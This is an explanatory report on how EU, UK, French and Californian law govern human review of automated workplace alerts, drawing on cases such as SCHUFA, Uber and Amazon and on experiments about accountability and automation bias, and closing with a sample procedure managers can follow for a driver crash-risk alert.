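Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers threshold rules as well as predictive scores because it applies however simple or sophisticated the software is. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the right as a prohibition in principle, which binds a company even if the person affected never invokes it.

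Whether Article 22 applies to an alert depends on what happens to the employee as a result. A friendly question about a low pick rate has no significant effect, while dismissal clearly does. A formal warning is harder to classify, but its effect might be significant if it costs the employee a bonus or brings dismissal closer.

The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Employers will seldom find these easy to use. Dismissing someone without human review is hardly necessary if a manager could review the case, and regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when refusing might annoy their employer. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the employee obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data,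 so a system that automatically issued warnings for sick days would be especially hard to justify.

### A manager who always follows the software

In the 2023 case, a lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and lenders made the decisions. Software vendors make much the same point when they tell employers that a score is for guidance only.

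The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision under Article 22 when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a consumer's application in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's legal protection. The agency would escape Article 22 because it had only prepared a decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated it.

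Suppose a manager receives the 114 alerts from the earlier example, of which only 16 are correct, and gives 110 of the employees a final warning. Even though the manager signed every warning, the employees could argue that the software determined the outcome, either because the score was itself the decision, as in the SCHUFA case, or because the manager's involvement was too slight to count.

How often a manager agrees with the alerts would not settle the matter, because a manager who carefully checks alerts that are right 92% of the time should uphold about 92% of them. The judges set no percentage, and their reasoning about a gap in legal protection depended partly on a separate credit agency being involved. When an employer runs the software itself, or a vendor runs it on the employer's instructions, the employer is still responsible for the data and ought to be able to get an explanation.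 The argument about slight involvement may then be stronger than the argument about a gap. Even so, Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from a London barristers' chambers, includes employment among the fields in which lawyers need to know the ruling.

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person is genuinely involved in the decision, and the employee then loses the rights that go with it, including the right to express a view. A manager who considers the whole file carefully and then dismisses the employee without speaking to them or giving a reason has complied with Article 22. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the employee can ask for the data and have errors corrected.

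### Uber's risk team

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but a Dutch dispute between Uber and its drivers shows how a court can apply a similar standard.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that its software only signalled possible fraud, and that an "Operational Risk team" then decided whether to end the driver's access. A court in Amsterdam accepted this description in 2021 because the drivers had not disputed it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven (EU Law Analysis, 2021).

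On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and found that the deactivations were solely automated. It considered the team's role little more than symbolic because Uber had not shown what its staff contributed or what qualified them to judge. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers had received a notice accusing them of fraud and had no personal contact with Uber. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber had described the deactivations as final. The lack of a conversation appears to have counted against Uber, though the ruling does not require one in every case.

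Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of noncompliance. The penalties concerned two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. In a 2025 case about another credit score, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's highest court likewise required companies to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied, and left it to regulators and courts to weigh any trade secrets.

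The Amsterdam court's rulings of April 2023 also covered Ola, another ride-hailing company. The court treated several other processes as automated decisions, including the calculation of "fraud probability scores", which closely resemble predictive alerts. These are Dutch rulings about platform drivers, so courts elsewhere need not follow them. But Article 22 does not distinguish between platform drivers and office staff, and an employer that claims a manager reviewed an alert should expect to have to prove it.

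### Amazon's idle-time indicators in France

The French case against Amazon was about whether an employer may produce certain alerts at all. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company that runs Amazon's French warehouses €32 million, partly because it considered three indicators unlawful:

- "Idle time" was the ten-minute inactivity alert mentioned earlier.
- "Latency under ten minutes" signalled interruptions of between one and ten minutes.
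- "Stow Machine Gun" signalled that a worker had scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, which could mean a mistake.

The regulator accepted that Amazon needed to monitor its operations closely. It objected to the first two indicators because workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. It also thought supervisors could use real-time data and, for example, weekly totals to decide whom to coach or move to another task, without needing a month of detailed figures on each worker.

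Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) reports that the judges found the indicators lawful because these did not exceed what Amazon's legitimate interests required or interfere excessively with workers' privacy, health and safety. But they ruled that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all the indicators for 31 days, for various purposes, without distinguishing between them. The court cut the fine to €15 million.

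According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the judges gave more weight than the regulator had to the limits on each indicator. The idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes without a scan during one of four "direct tasks", and it did not govern workers' legal breaks. The latency indicator covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. The scanning-speed indicator was meant to catch storage errors and did not require anyone to work at a particular speed.

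Neither decision specifies how a manager must respond to an idle-time alert. A manager may still ask the worker what happened, but the ruling does not require the manager to believe a good answer or record it. The limit on storage makes it harder for a manager to build a case against someone from weeks of small gaps. It could also make it harder for a worker to show that the same scanner failed repeatedly. The court objected to the employer keeping every indicator for 31 days without showing why this was necessary, so an employer could still keep particular records for a dispute.

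### Stronger rules for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules apply to decisions that automated systems make or support, so a platform can't avoid the rules by having a manager approve the software's recommendations, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 10 of the directive requires that a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that is equally harmful. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their systems and must evaluate the effects of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The staff responsible for oversight and evaluation must have the competence, training and authority to do this work, including the authority to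 override automated decisions.

The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. In the earlier model, this lowers *M*, what the manager stands to lose by ignoring an alert that proves correct. The protection is unusual because most rules on human oversight let a person overrule software but don't address what might happen to them for doing so.

Article 11 gives workers several rights after a decision:

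- They can get an explanation, orally or in writing, of any decision that an automated system took or supported.
- They can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority.
- For serious decisions such as suspension, they must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
- They can request a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

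The conversation is optional for the worker and takes place after the decision. A driver may therefore lose a day's work before anyone hears that the supposed fraud was a faulty GPS signal.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. If a country missed the deadline, its workers usually can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so their rights in practice depend on national legislation. The directive doesn't cover an Amazon warehouse worker with an ordinary employment contract, even though the software may measure that worker more closely than it measures a courier.

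### The AI Act's delayed duties for employers

The EU's AI Act covers a wider range of workplaces. Its list of high-risk uses includes making decisions about promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating people at work. A score that managers use to see which drivers are likely to crash would probably fall into this category.

An employer using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company that makes the system must design it so that these people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the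 main elements of the decision, but the Act does not give them a right to talk to the manager.

These duties for employers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms the new date.

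Even then, many alerts will remain outside these duties. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as a program that counts absences or complaints. An employer could therefore have to train a manager who receives crash-risk scores but not one who receives absence alerts, although either kind of alert could lead to dismissal.

Some alerts are unlawful even if a person reviews them. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An alert that a call-centre worker's tone of voice is unhappy is therefore unlawful even if a sympathetic manager handles it. The Act's preamble does not count fatigue as an emotion, so the ban does not cover a camera that detects a driver yawning.

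### Proposals to change the EU's rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would remove one of the best arguments against automated dismissal. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would move away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions.

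Member states appear to have been unconvinced by the Commission's proposal. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft of their compromise left the change out. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks on the final law could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the EU adopts a new law.

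The Parliament has also proposed giving all workers protections like those platform workers have. In a December 2025 resolution, it asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management under which a human would make decisions on matters such as hiring, dismissal and pay. The resolution does not bind the Commission. If such a law, like the platform directive, covered decisions that software only supports, it would apply to most serious decisions based on alerts, including alerts from threshold rules.

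### The United Kingdom after the 2025 data law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. In most cases, an employer may now let software alone make a significant decision about an employee, provided the employer tells them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

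The new law treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate a person, for example their performance or reliability. A British manager who approves every alert might therefore fail the test, as an EU manager might. The British employer would then usually owe the employee the safeguards, whereas an EU employer might have broken a ban.

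Decisions based on health data and other sensitive information are still more tightly restricted, so a British employer has more freedom to automate a warning for slow work than one for sick days.

### California's rules and a vetoed bill

American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, and no general federal law requires a person to review an automated decision. California has gone further than most states. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law, which excludes many small employers.

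The regulations apply when software replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. To count as involved, a person must do all of the following:

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it in the decision
- review the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that review.

This is one of the clearest legal descriptions of what a manager should do with an alert. However, employers do not have to meet this standard, because it only determines whether the rules apply. An employer whose managers do not meet it must give notice, answer employees' requests for information about how it used the software, and generally let employees opt out. The employer does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets employees appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision.

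The No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. An employer relying mainly on software would have needed a human reviewer to gather other evidence, such as personnel files, supervisors' evaluations or interviews with witnesses. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were so broad that they would cover even harmless tools. Its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

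Under anti-discrimination rules that took effect in October 2025, California also requires employers to keep for four years the data from automated systems used in employment decisions. This preserves evidence that workers may need to prove discrimination. The French ruling against Amazon for keeping data for 31 days, by contrast, was meant to protect workers from excessive surveillance.

### Where the law requires a conversation

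The strongest duty to talk to an employee comes from ordinary dismissal law, which applies whether or not software was involved. A French employer must invite an employee to an interview before deciding on dismissal, and must then give its reasons in a letter. Under the Acas code on discipline, British employers should hold a meeting and let the employee respond before deciding on a penalty. Employment tribunals take the code into account, and can increase an employee's compensation by up to 25% if the employer unreasonably ignored it.

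The table compares the main rules with French dismissal law.

| Rule | Must a person be involved? | Competence and power to override | Stated reason | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, for significant decisions, with exceptions | Regulators expect both | Information on the logic if software alone decides | No, but a right to express a view under the contract and consent exceptions |
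| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to suspend, dismiss or do similar harm | Yes | Yes, in writing for serious decisions | Yes, if the worker asks |
| AI Act (employers' duties from December 2027) | Yes, to oversee the system | Yes | Explanation on request | No |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually only if the employee asks | No explicit requirement | Information about the decision | No, but a right to make representations |
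| California privacy regulations (from January 2027) | No, but the employee can opt out or appeal | Yes, for the review or appeal to count | Information on request | No |
| French dismissal law | Yes, to hold the interview | No explicit requirement | Yes, in writing | Yes, before dismissal |

These rules protect employees much less when the response to an alert is small or hidden, such as when a manager passes someone over for a project because an alert predicted they would quit. Article 22 applies only if the loss is serious, and dismissal law does not apply because the employee still has a job. The employee may also never learn of the alert, and so would have no reason to ask for an explanation.

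## Which design measures make managers answerable for their response?

Many laws require a person to respond to an alert but leave the employer to decide how. An employer can require managers to talk to the employee and record their reasons, and can have a superior review the decision. It can also keep the number of alerts low enough for managers to do this properly. Laboratory experiments suggest that people often check software more carefully when they have to account for their decisions. However, nobody appears to have tested a full procedure like this on alerts about employees, and extra rules can backfire. Sales at a German bakery chain seem to have risen after it dropped two of its checklists.

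### Accountability for the process or for the outcome

An employer can judge managers by how they dealt with an alert (process accountability) or by how things turned out (outcome accountability). Suppose two managers each receive a fatigue alert about a driver. One phones the driver, checks the week's hours, finds nothing wrong and lets the driver carry on. The driver crashes that afternoon. The other manager deletes the alert unread, and that driver has no accident. An employer that looks only at outcomes will blame the first manager and won't learn that the second ignored an alert.

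Outcomes are a poor guide to one manager's conduct because each manager handles so few alerts. If only 14% of alerts are correct, nearly half of the managers who receive five in a year could delete every one without making a visible mistake. Judging by outcomes can also be unfair to managers who had good reason to trust the software. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers may blame users for a bad result even when the users were right to rely on the system.

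Process accountability is easier to fake, because a manager can ask the driver one question, copy last month's reasons into the form and appear to have done everything properly.

Outcomes are better evidence about the person who sets the cut-off, because that choice affects every alert. A firm can reasonably ask that person why 98 of 114 alerts were false. It therefore makes sense to judge line managers mainly on process and the people who configure the software mainly on results.

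### Experiments on accountability

The best-known experiments on this question come from aviation research. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used flight simulations in which an automated aid sometimes made mistakes. According to *Check the box!*, participants showed less automation bias if they were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both are forms of outcome accountability, which is easier to apply in a simulation where the experimenter knows every right answer.

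In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested some simpler measures on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. During simulated flights, an aid gave them six wrong directives. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and map never were, so they could have caught every mistake by checking them. The table shows how many of the six directives they followed.

| What participants learned beforehand | Wrong directives followed |
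|---|---|
| They could check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid's directives | 3.31 |
| They must check, and people tend to make two specific errors with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the training about specific errors made a significant difference. Adding "Verify" to every directive had no detectable effect, and neither did having a second person help watch the instruments. A policy that merely tells managers to verify alerts is therefore unlikely to do much. Employers could instead show managers real examples of false alerts and tell them how common these are.

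In an earlier experiment in the same report, people with an automated aid gave more correct responses overall (89 out of 100, compared with 84 without it). But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while people without an aid missed 0.2. Managers who concentrate on answering alerts may also pay less attention to employees without alerts, including the four dangerous drivers the software missed in the earlier example.

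Accountability may have less effect on professionals. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) tested pilots of aircraft with highly automated cockpits and found that imposing accountability on them did not significantly change their performance. Pilots may already feel accountable, since a mistake could kill them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that an employer can produce the same effect with a rule.

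Newer tests are also mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* tested process accountability in 40 participants, half of whom were told that they would have to justify their strategy. That half took more time and shared more resources with an AI partner, so accountability changed their behaviour, but the study does not show that it improved their judgement.

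The experiment in *Check the box!* is closer to a manager's work, because its participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who read about possible system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but those who read that they were responsible for the decision did not. Telling people they are responsible may be too weak a measure if they have no "forum", Bovens' term for someone who can ask them to explain themselves.

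Accountability could also make managers too sceptical of alerts. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue that people analyse advice more critically when they are more accountable, so they may give an algorithm less credit for a good but imperfect record. That would help an employee who is wrongly flagged, but it could lead a manager to dismiss a correct warning about fatigue.

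These experiments give an employer some reason to hold managers accountable for their responses and at least as much reason to teach them about false alerts. Many participants were students doing short tasks, and none had to confront someone they worked with. The question is still open even for simpler decisions. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a trial that runs until December 2027, is testing how accountability for an AI tool's errors affects people who forecast demand for products.

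### A named owner and a deadline

When several people can see an alert, each may assume that someone else will deal with it. To prevent this, the software can assign every alert to one manager with a deadline, and notify that manager's superior if the manager hasn't responded by then. A deputy should take over when the manager is away.

The evidence for giving each alert a single owner is indirect. In Skitka's experiment, both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments, yet pairs made as many errors as people working alone. In the earlier experiment, participants who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors. The results don't show that one owner does better than two, but they suggest that adding recipients to an alert is unlikely to help.

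Deadlines can cause hasty decisions, as in the invented haulage firm that gave managers five days to close each alert. The firm could instead set a deadline for first contact with the driver, perhaps the same day for a fatigue alert and a week for an absence alert. The manager could then hear the driver's answer and check it before deciding. The alert's owner also needs the authority to act on what they find, because otherwise naming an owner only determines in advance who will be blamed.

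### A required conversation before any penalty

Requiring managers to talk to the employee before acting on an alert is meant to keep them from simply deferring to it. The personnel department can refuse to process a warning, suspension or dismissal unless the manager has shown the employee the facts behind the alert and recorded the employee's answer. A driver flagged for braking, for example, can then explain that the route passes four schools before the firm acts.

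Field studies found that conversations with staff can make driving safer, reduce quitting and lead to fewer arrests, but none measured whether they prevent wrongful penalties. The case for that benefit rests on the argument that employees often have information that the software doesn't. Requiring a conversation also doesn't guarantee that it happens. The southwestern police department required a meeting after every alert, but sergeants recorded one for only 80% of first alerts.

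The main drawback is the time the meeting takes, and a manager who has already decided may treat it as a formality. When an alert is about burnout or mood, a compulsory conversation can also pressure employees to discuss private matters. An employer can require managers to offer the conversation but let employees decline.

### Written reasons for either decision

Employers often want an explanation when a manager overrides the software, but requiring one only for overrides makes following the alert the easier choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a paragraph to override an alert but only a click to agree with it creates the same problem.

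The opposite imbalance is also possible. The southwestern police sergeants had extra work only if they chose formal action. An employer can avoid favouring either response by asking for the same short record whether or not the manager takes formal action: what the manager checked, what the employee said and the reasons for the decision.

Zhang argues in *Making AI-supported HR decisions accountable* that human involvement achieves little if managers don't have to answer for how they rely on the software. Written reasons help hold managers to account because a superior can compare them with the file. The evidence that written reasons improve decisions is indirect and comes from the experiments on accountability.

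Some managers may follow a doubtful alert because they fear blame for overriding it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested a similar concern about judges in two survey experiments with three representative American samples. They expected that agreeing or disagreeing with an algorithm would affect how much people blamed a judge, but found no support for the effects they predicted. These results may not apply to managers, who depend more on a superior's opinion than on the public's. An employer can reduce the fear by promising not to punish a well-reasoned override that turns out to be wrong.

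Written reasons can also end up in court. *Early Identification Systems* (2020), guidance from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), lists this among police departments' concerns about alert systems, along with liability for having a system and failing to use it. The association still thinks a system is more likely to protect a department, because it shows an effort to correct problems.

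### Power to correct the record

Managers should be able to mark an event as an error so that the software stops counting it. Otherwise, the event can still count towards the next alert, even if the manager accepted that the first alert was false and took no action. For example, if a driver has three alerts on file and a faulty sensor caused one of them, a personnel officer who later counts the alerts will still see three.

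The employer can also use the corrections to learn how often alerts are wrong and why. If half of the corrections concern the same model of sensor, the employer can replace those sensors instead of holding the same conversation with dozens of drivers.

There is no direct evidence on how well this measure works, and managers can abuse it. They might clear the records of employees they like, or hide their own bad results, as one Amazon worker said managers did with hours. One respondent to the survey in *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. An employer can make such abuse harder by keeping the original entry, logging who changed it and why, and comparing how often different managers make corrections.

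### The employee's right to see and contest the alert

The employee may be the only person who can tell that an alert is wrong, so they need to see it before the manager decides. They should get the facts behind the alert, not just the label or score, and be able to add a comment to the file. If they dispute the decision, someone other than the manager should review it, since the manager may be reluctant to admit a mistake. This gives the employee some of the power that a forum has under Bovens' definition. It also helps employees who get on badly with their manager, who may not believe their explanations.

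The case for this right again rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. IACP takes no position on whether officers should have access to the information in police systems and leaves the decision to each department.

Employees who know the rules can find ways around them. Chappidi and colleagues give the example of "coffee badging", in which people enter the office just long enough to record a visit. Amazon responded by setting minimum visit times, and other employers can expect similar workarounds and countermeasures with any simple threshold. Keeping the rules secret would not necessarily prevent this, since workers share what they learn, as Amazon's warehouse workers did online. Secrecy would also make it harder for honest employees to point out errors.

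### Review by someone above the manager

Written reasons make managers answerable only if someone reads them. Reading a random sample takes a superior less time than reading every response and still gives managers a good reason to be careful. If the superior reviews one response in five, a manager with five alerts a year has a 67% chance of having at least one response reviewed. For 114 alerts, the superior would read about 23 files, which would take just under eight hours at 20 minutes each.

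The sample should include alerts that managers followed, alerts they overrode and alerts they never answered. Reviewing only cases in which employees were dismissed would reveal some wrongful penalties but none of the correct alerts that managers ignored. The reviewer should see the evidence before seeing the manager's decision and, where possible, should not know what happened afterwards. A reviewer who knows that a driver later crashed may judge any earlier decision to do nothing as careless.

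IACP recommends a heavier procedure. The supervisor discusses the case with the employee and then with a commander, they record their decision and reasons, and the proposed action goes up the chain of command for approval. The department also audits the whole system regularly, such as every year. Requiring approval before a serious penalty is sensible because it can stop a mistake before it does harm. But a manager who knows that two more people will sign the form may check the alert less carefully, and adding a second person did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

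### Thresholds that fit the time available

All these measures fail if managers have no time for them. If dealing with an alert properly takes 45 minutes, the 114 alerts in the earlier example would take about 86 hours, and managers would spend about 74 of those hours on the 98 false ones. The table compares this workload with that under the stricter cut-off from the same example.

| Cut-off | Alerts | Correct alerts | Total hours | Hours per correct alert |
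|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 114 | 16 | 85.5 | 5.3 |
| Stricter | 32 | 12 | 24 | 2 |

The looser cut-off finds four more drivers at serious risk of a crash, but it takes another 61.5 hours, or about 15 hours for each extra driver. A firm might gladly spend that time to prevent a fatal crash, but few would do so to find one more person who leaves the office early.

The looser cut-off helps managers find more dangerous drivers only if they have enough time to investigate the alerts. Suppose they have 40 hours between them, enough to investigate 53 alerts. If they choose 53 of the 114 without knowing which are correct, they will reach seven or eight of the 16 dangerous drivers on average. They could instead spend 21 minutes on each of the 114, but that may not be long enough to find out about the schools. With the stricter cut-off, they can investigate all 32 alerts, reach all 12 dangerous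 drivers among them and have 16 hours left.

The Council on Criminal Justice similarly recommends that police departments base alert thresholds on how many officers they can properly help, because flagging too many could dilute the help each one gets. Productivity targets can add to the effect of time pressure. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that these targets encourage people to routinely accept software's output instead of examining it.

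With a stricter cut-off, the software misses more dangerous drivers. But an employer that sends more alerts than managers can investigate will also miss some drivers, depending on which alerts managers happen to open. Setting the cut-off openly at least makes a senior person answerable for the choice. If the missed cases are unacceptable, the employer can give managers more time.

### Human oversight as an excuse

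A more basic objection to these measures is that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) after reviewing 41 policies that require such oversight. As a result, these policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge instead of showing that the software works.

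An employer asked why 86% of its alerts are false could likewise produce a signed form for each one and say that a manager always decides. The forms would make the system look fairer without making the alerts more accurate, and employees would still have to explain themselves repeatedly.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification. In a workplace, a union or works council could do the review. This would put the burden on the employer instead of the line manager.

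The objection applies most strongly to predictive scores that managers can't check. It is weaker for a count of absences, where the manager can look at the dates and ask the employee about them. Even there, an employer should test whether managers catch false alerts before relying on them to do so.

### When record-keeping changes the work

Records can also change the conduct they are supposed to document. Chappidi and colleagues use the term "accountability capture" for when an organisation rearranges its work to produce the records that accountability requires, which has further effects, some of them unintended. A manager who has to log every conversation about an alert might hold more of them, but might also avoid the informal chat that would have solved the problem.

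The researchers surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Some described colleagues who became more careful. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping, and a few described staff who became less active or depressed. Forty-seven respondents said their organisations also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance. A manager who expects this may write down reasons that sound good instead of the real ones.

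The survey can't show how often managers would evade a rule about alerts, because the respondents worked with many kinds of system and reported what they had noticed about other people. It does suggest that most organisations can keep such records without widespread resistance.

### The bakery that removed two checklists

The clearest evidence that monitoring can do more harm than good comes from a German bakery chain with 145 stores. In *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025) first asked store managers and workers how useful each of the chain's checklists was and how long it took to complete. The company then removed two unpopular checklists from a randomly chosen half of its stores for ten months from April 2021.

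Every day, workers signed an "operational checklist" to confirm that they had, for example, made eye contact with customers and smiled. A "daily protocol" recorded cash, sold-out items, computer problems and messages for the next shift. Headquarters seldom looked at either document.

Sales in the stores without the checklists rose by 2.7% compared with the other stores, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Food waste and theft did not increase, and undercover shoppers found no decline in service. Four store managers quit in these stores, compared with ten in the others. Workers also reported more trust between themselves and headquarters. However, the company had told these stores that it trusted them, so part of the benefit may have come from that message.

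Some workers seem to have benefited from the checklists. Without them, quitting fell by about a third among trained workers but rose by about a fifth among untrained ones. Regional managers had predicted which stores would do better without the lists, and sales rose by 5% in those stores and not at all in the rest. An employer could ask managers which parts of its alert procedure are useful, and give new managers more structure than experienced ones.

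The bakery's checklists covered routine tasks, while a record about an alert concerns a decision that could lead to someone losing their job, so more paperwork may be justified. Friebel and colleagues suggest that a checklist is worth keeping if the problems it prevents would do more harm than the time it takes and the resentment it causes.

Suppose that managers mishandle one alert in 20, that each mistake costs the firm £2,000, and that written reasons prevent a fifth of these mistakes. The reasons then save an average of £20 per alert. If writing and reading them takes £15 of staff time per alert, they are worthwhile only if the resentment costs less than £5 per alert. The firm should also count the employee's losses, which would strengthen the case for written reasons.

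After the trial, the company dropped the operational checklist everywhere but brought back the daily protocol, which some workers had found useful. The trial removed both lists together, so we can't tell which one was harmful. The company's choice is still a sensible model for records about alerts, which would keep what another person needs to know and drop declarations that nobody reads.

### Asking managers for a result without sending alerts

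An employer can also hold managers accountable for a result and let them decide how to achieve it. For example, in the retail trial described in *Middle Managers, Personnel Turnover, and Performance*, the chief executive asked store managers to reduce quitting but sent them no alerts about individual employees. Quitting fell by a fifth to a quarter before the effect faded.

This is outcome accountability, which suits a store's quit rate better than a single alert because the rate reflects many employees. Managers were free to talk to anyone, and no employee had to answer for a prediction. The trial had no group with alerts, so it can't show which approach works better. But an employer considering software to predict resignations could try this cheaper approach first.

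The effect returned after a reminder, so managers may need regular reminders that someone is still interested. The managers also had a reason to lose interest, because the efficiency gains appeared only across the whole firm, while they gave up time with customers in their own stores. Managers who spend time on alerts may face the same conflict if their superiors judge them only on sales or output.

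### A sample procedure for one alert

The table applies these measures to a crash-risk alert about a driver. "Direct" means researchers have tested the step in a workplace, "indirect" means the evidence comes from other tasks or settings, and "argument" means the case for the step rests on reasoning or professional guidance. The line manager's four steps take 45 minutes in total.

| Step | Time | Basis |
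|---|---|---|
| The software sends the incidents behind the alert to one named manager, with a date for first contact | None | Argument |
| The alert does not propose a penalty | None | Indirect, from bail decisions in Kentucky |
| The manager checks the incidents, the route and the driver's recent hours | 10 minutes | Indirect, from experiments on choosing job applicants |
| The manager shows the driver the evidence and asks what happened | 20 minutes | Direct for safer driving, argument for preventing wrongful penalties |
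| The manager corrects any error, and the system keeps the original entry | 5 minutes | Argument |
| The manager writes down the reasons for acting or not acting | 10 minutes | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| The driver reads the entry and can ask another manager to review the decision | Varies | Argument |
| The personnel department blocks any penalty until the earlier steps are complete | A few minutes | Argument |
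| A senior manager reviews one response in five | 20 minutes per file reviewed | Indirect, from experiments on accountability |
| The firm counts correct and false alerts every year and adjusts the cut-off | A few hours a year | Argument |

If managers can't spare 45 minutes, the firm should cut the conversation last, because it has the best supporting evidence. The firm can shorten the written reasons to two sentences or raise the cut-off for alerts so that managers receive fewer. For a minor matter, such as a short day in the office, it can skip the formal steps unless the manager wants to impose a penalty.
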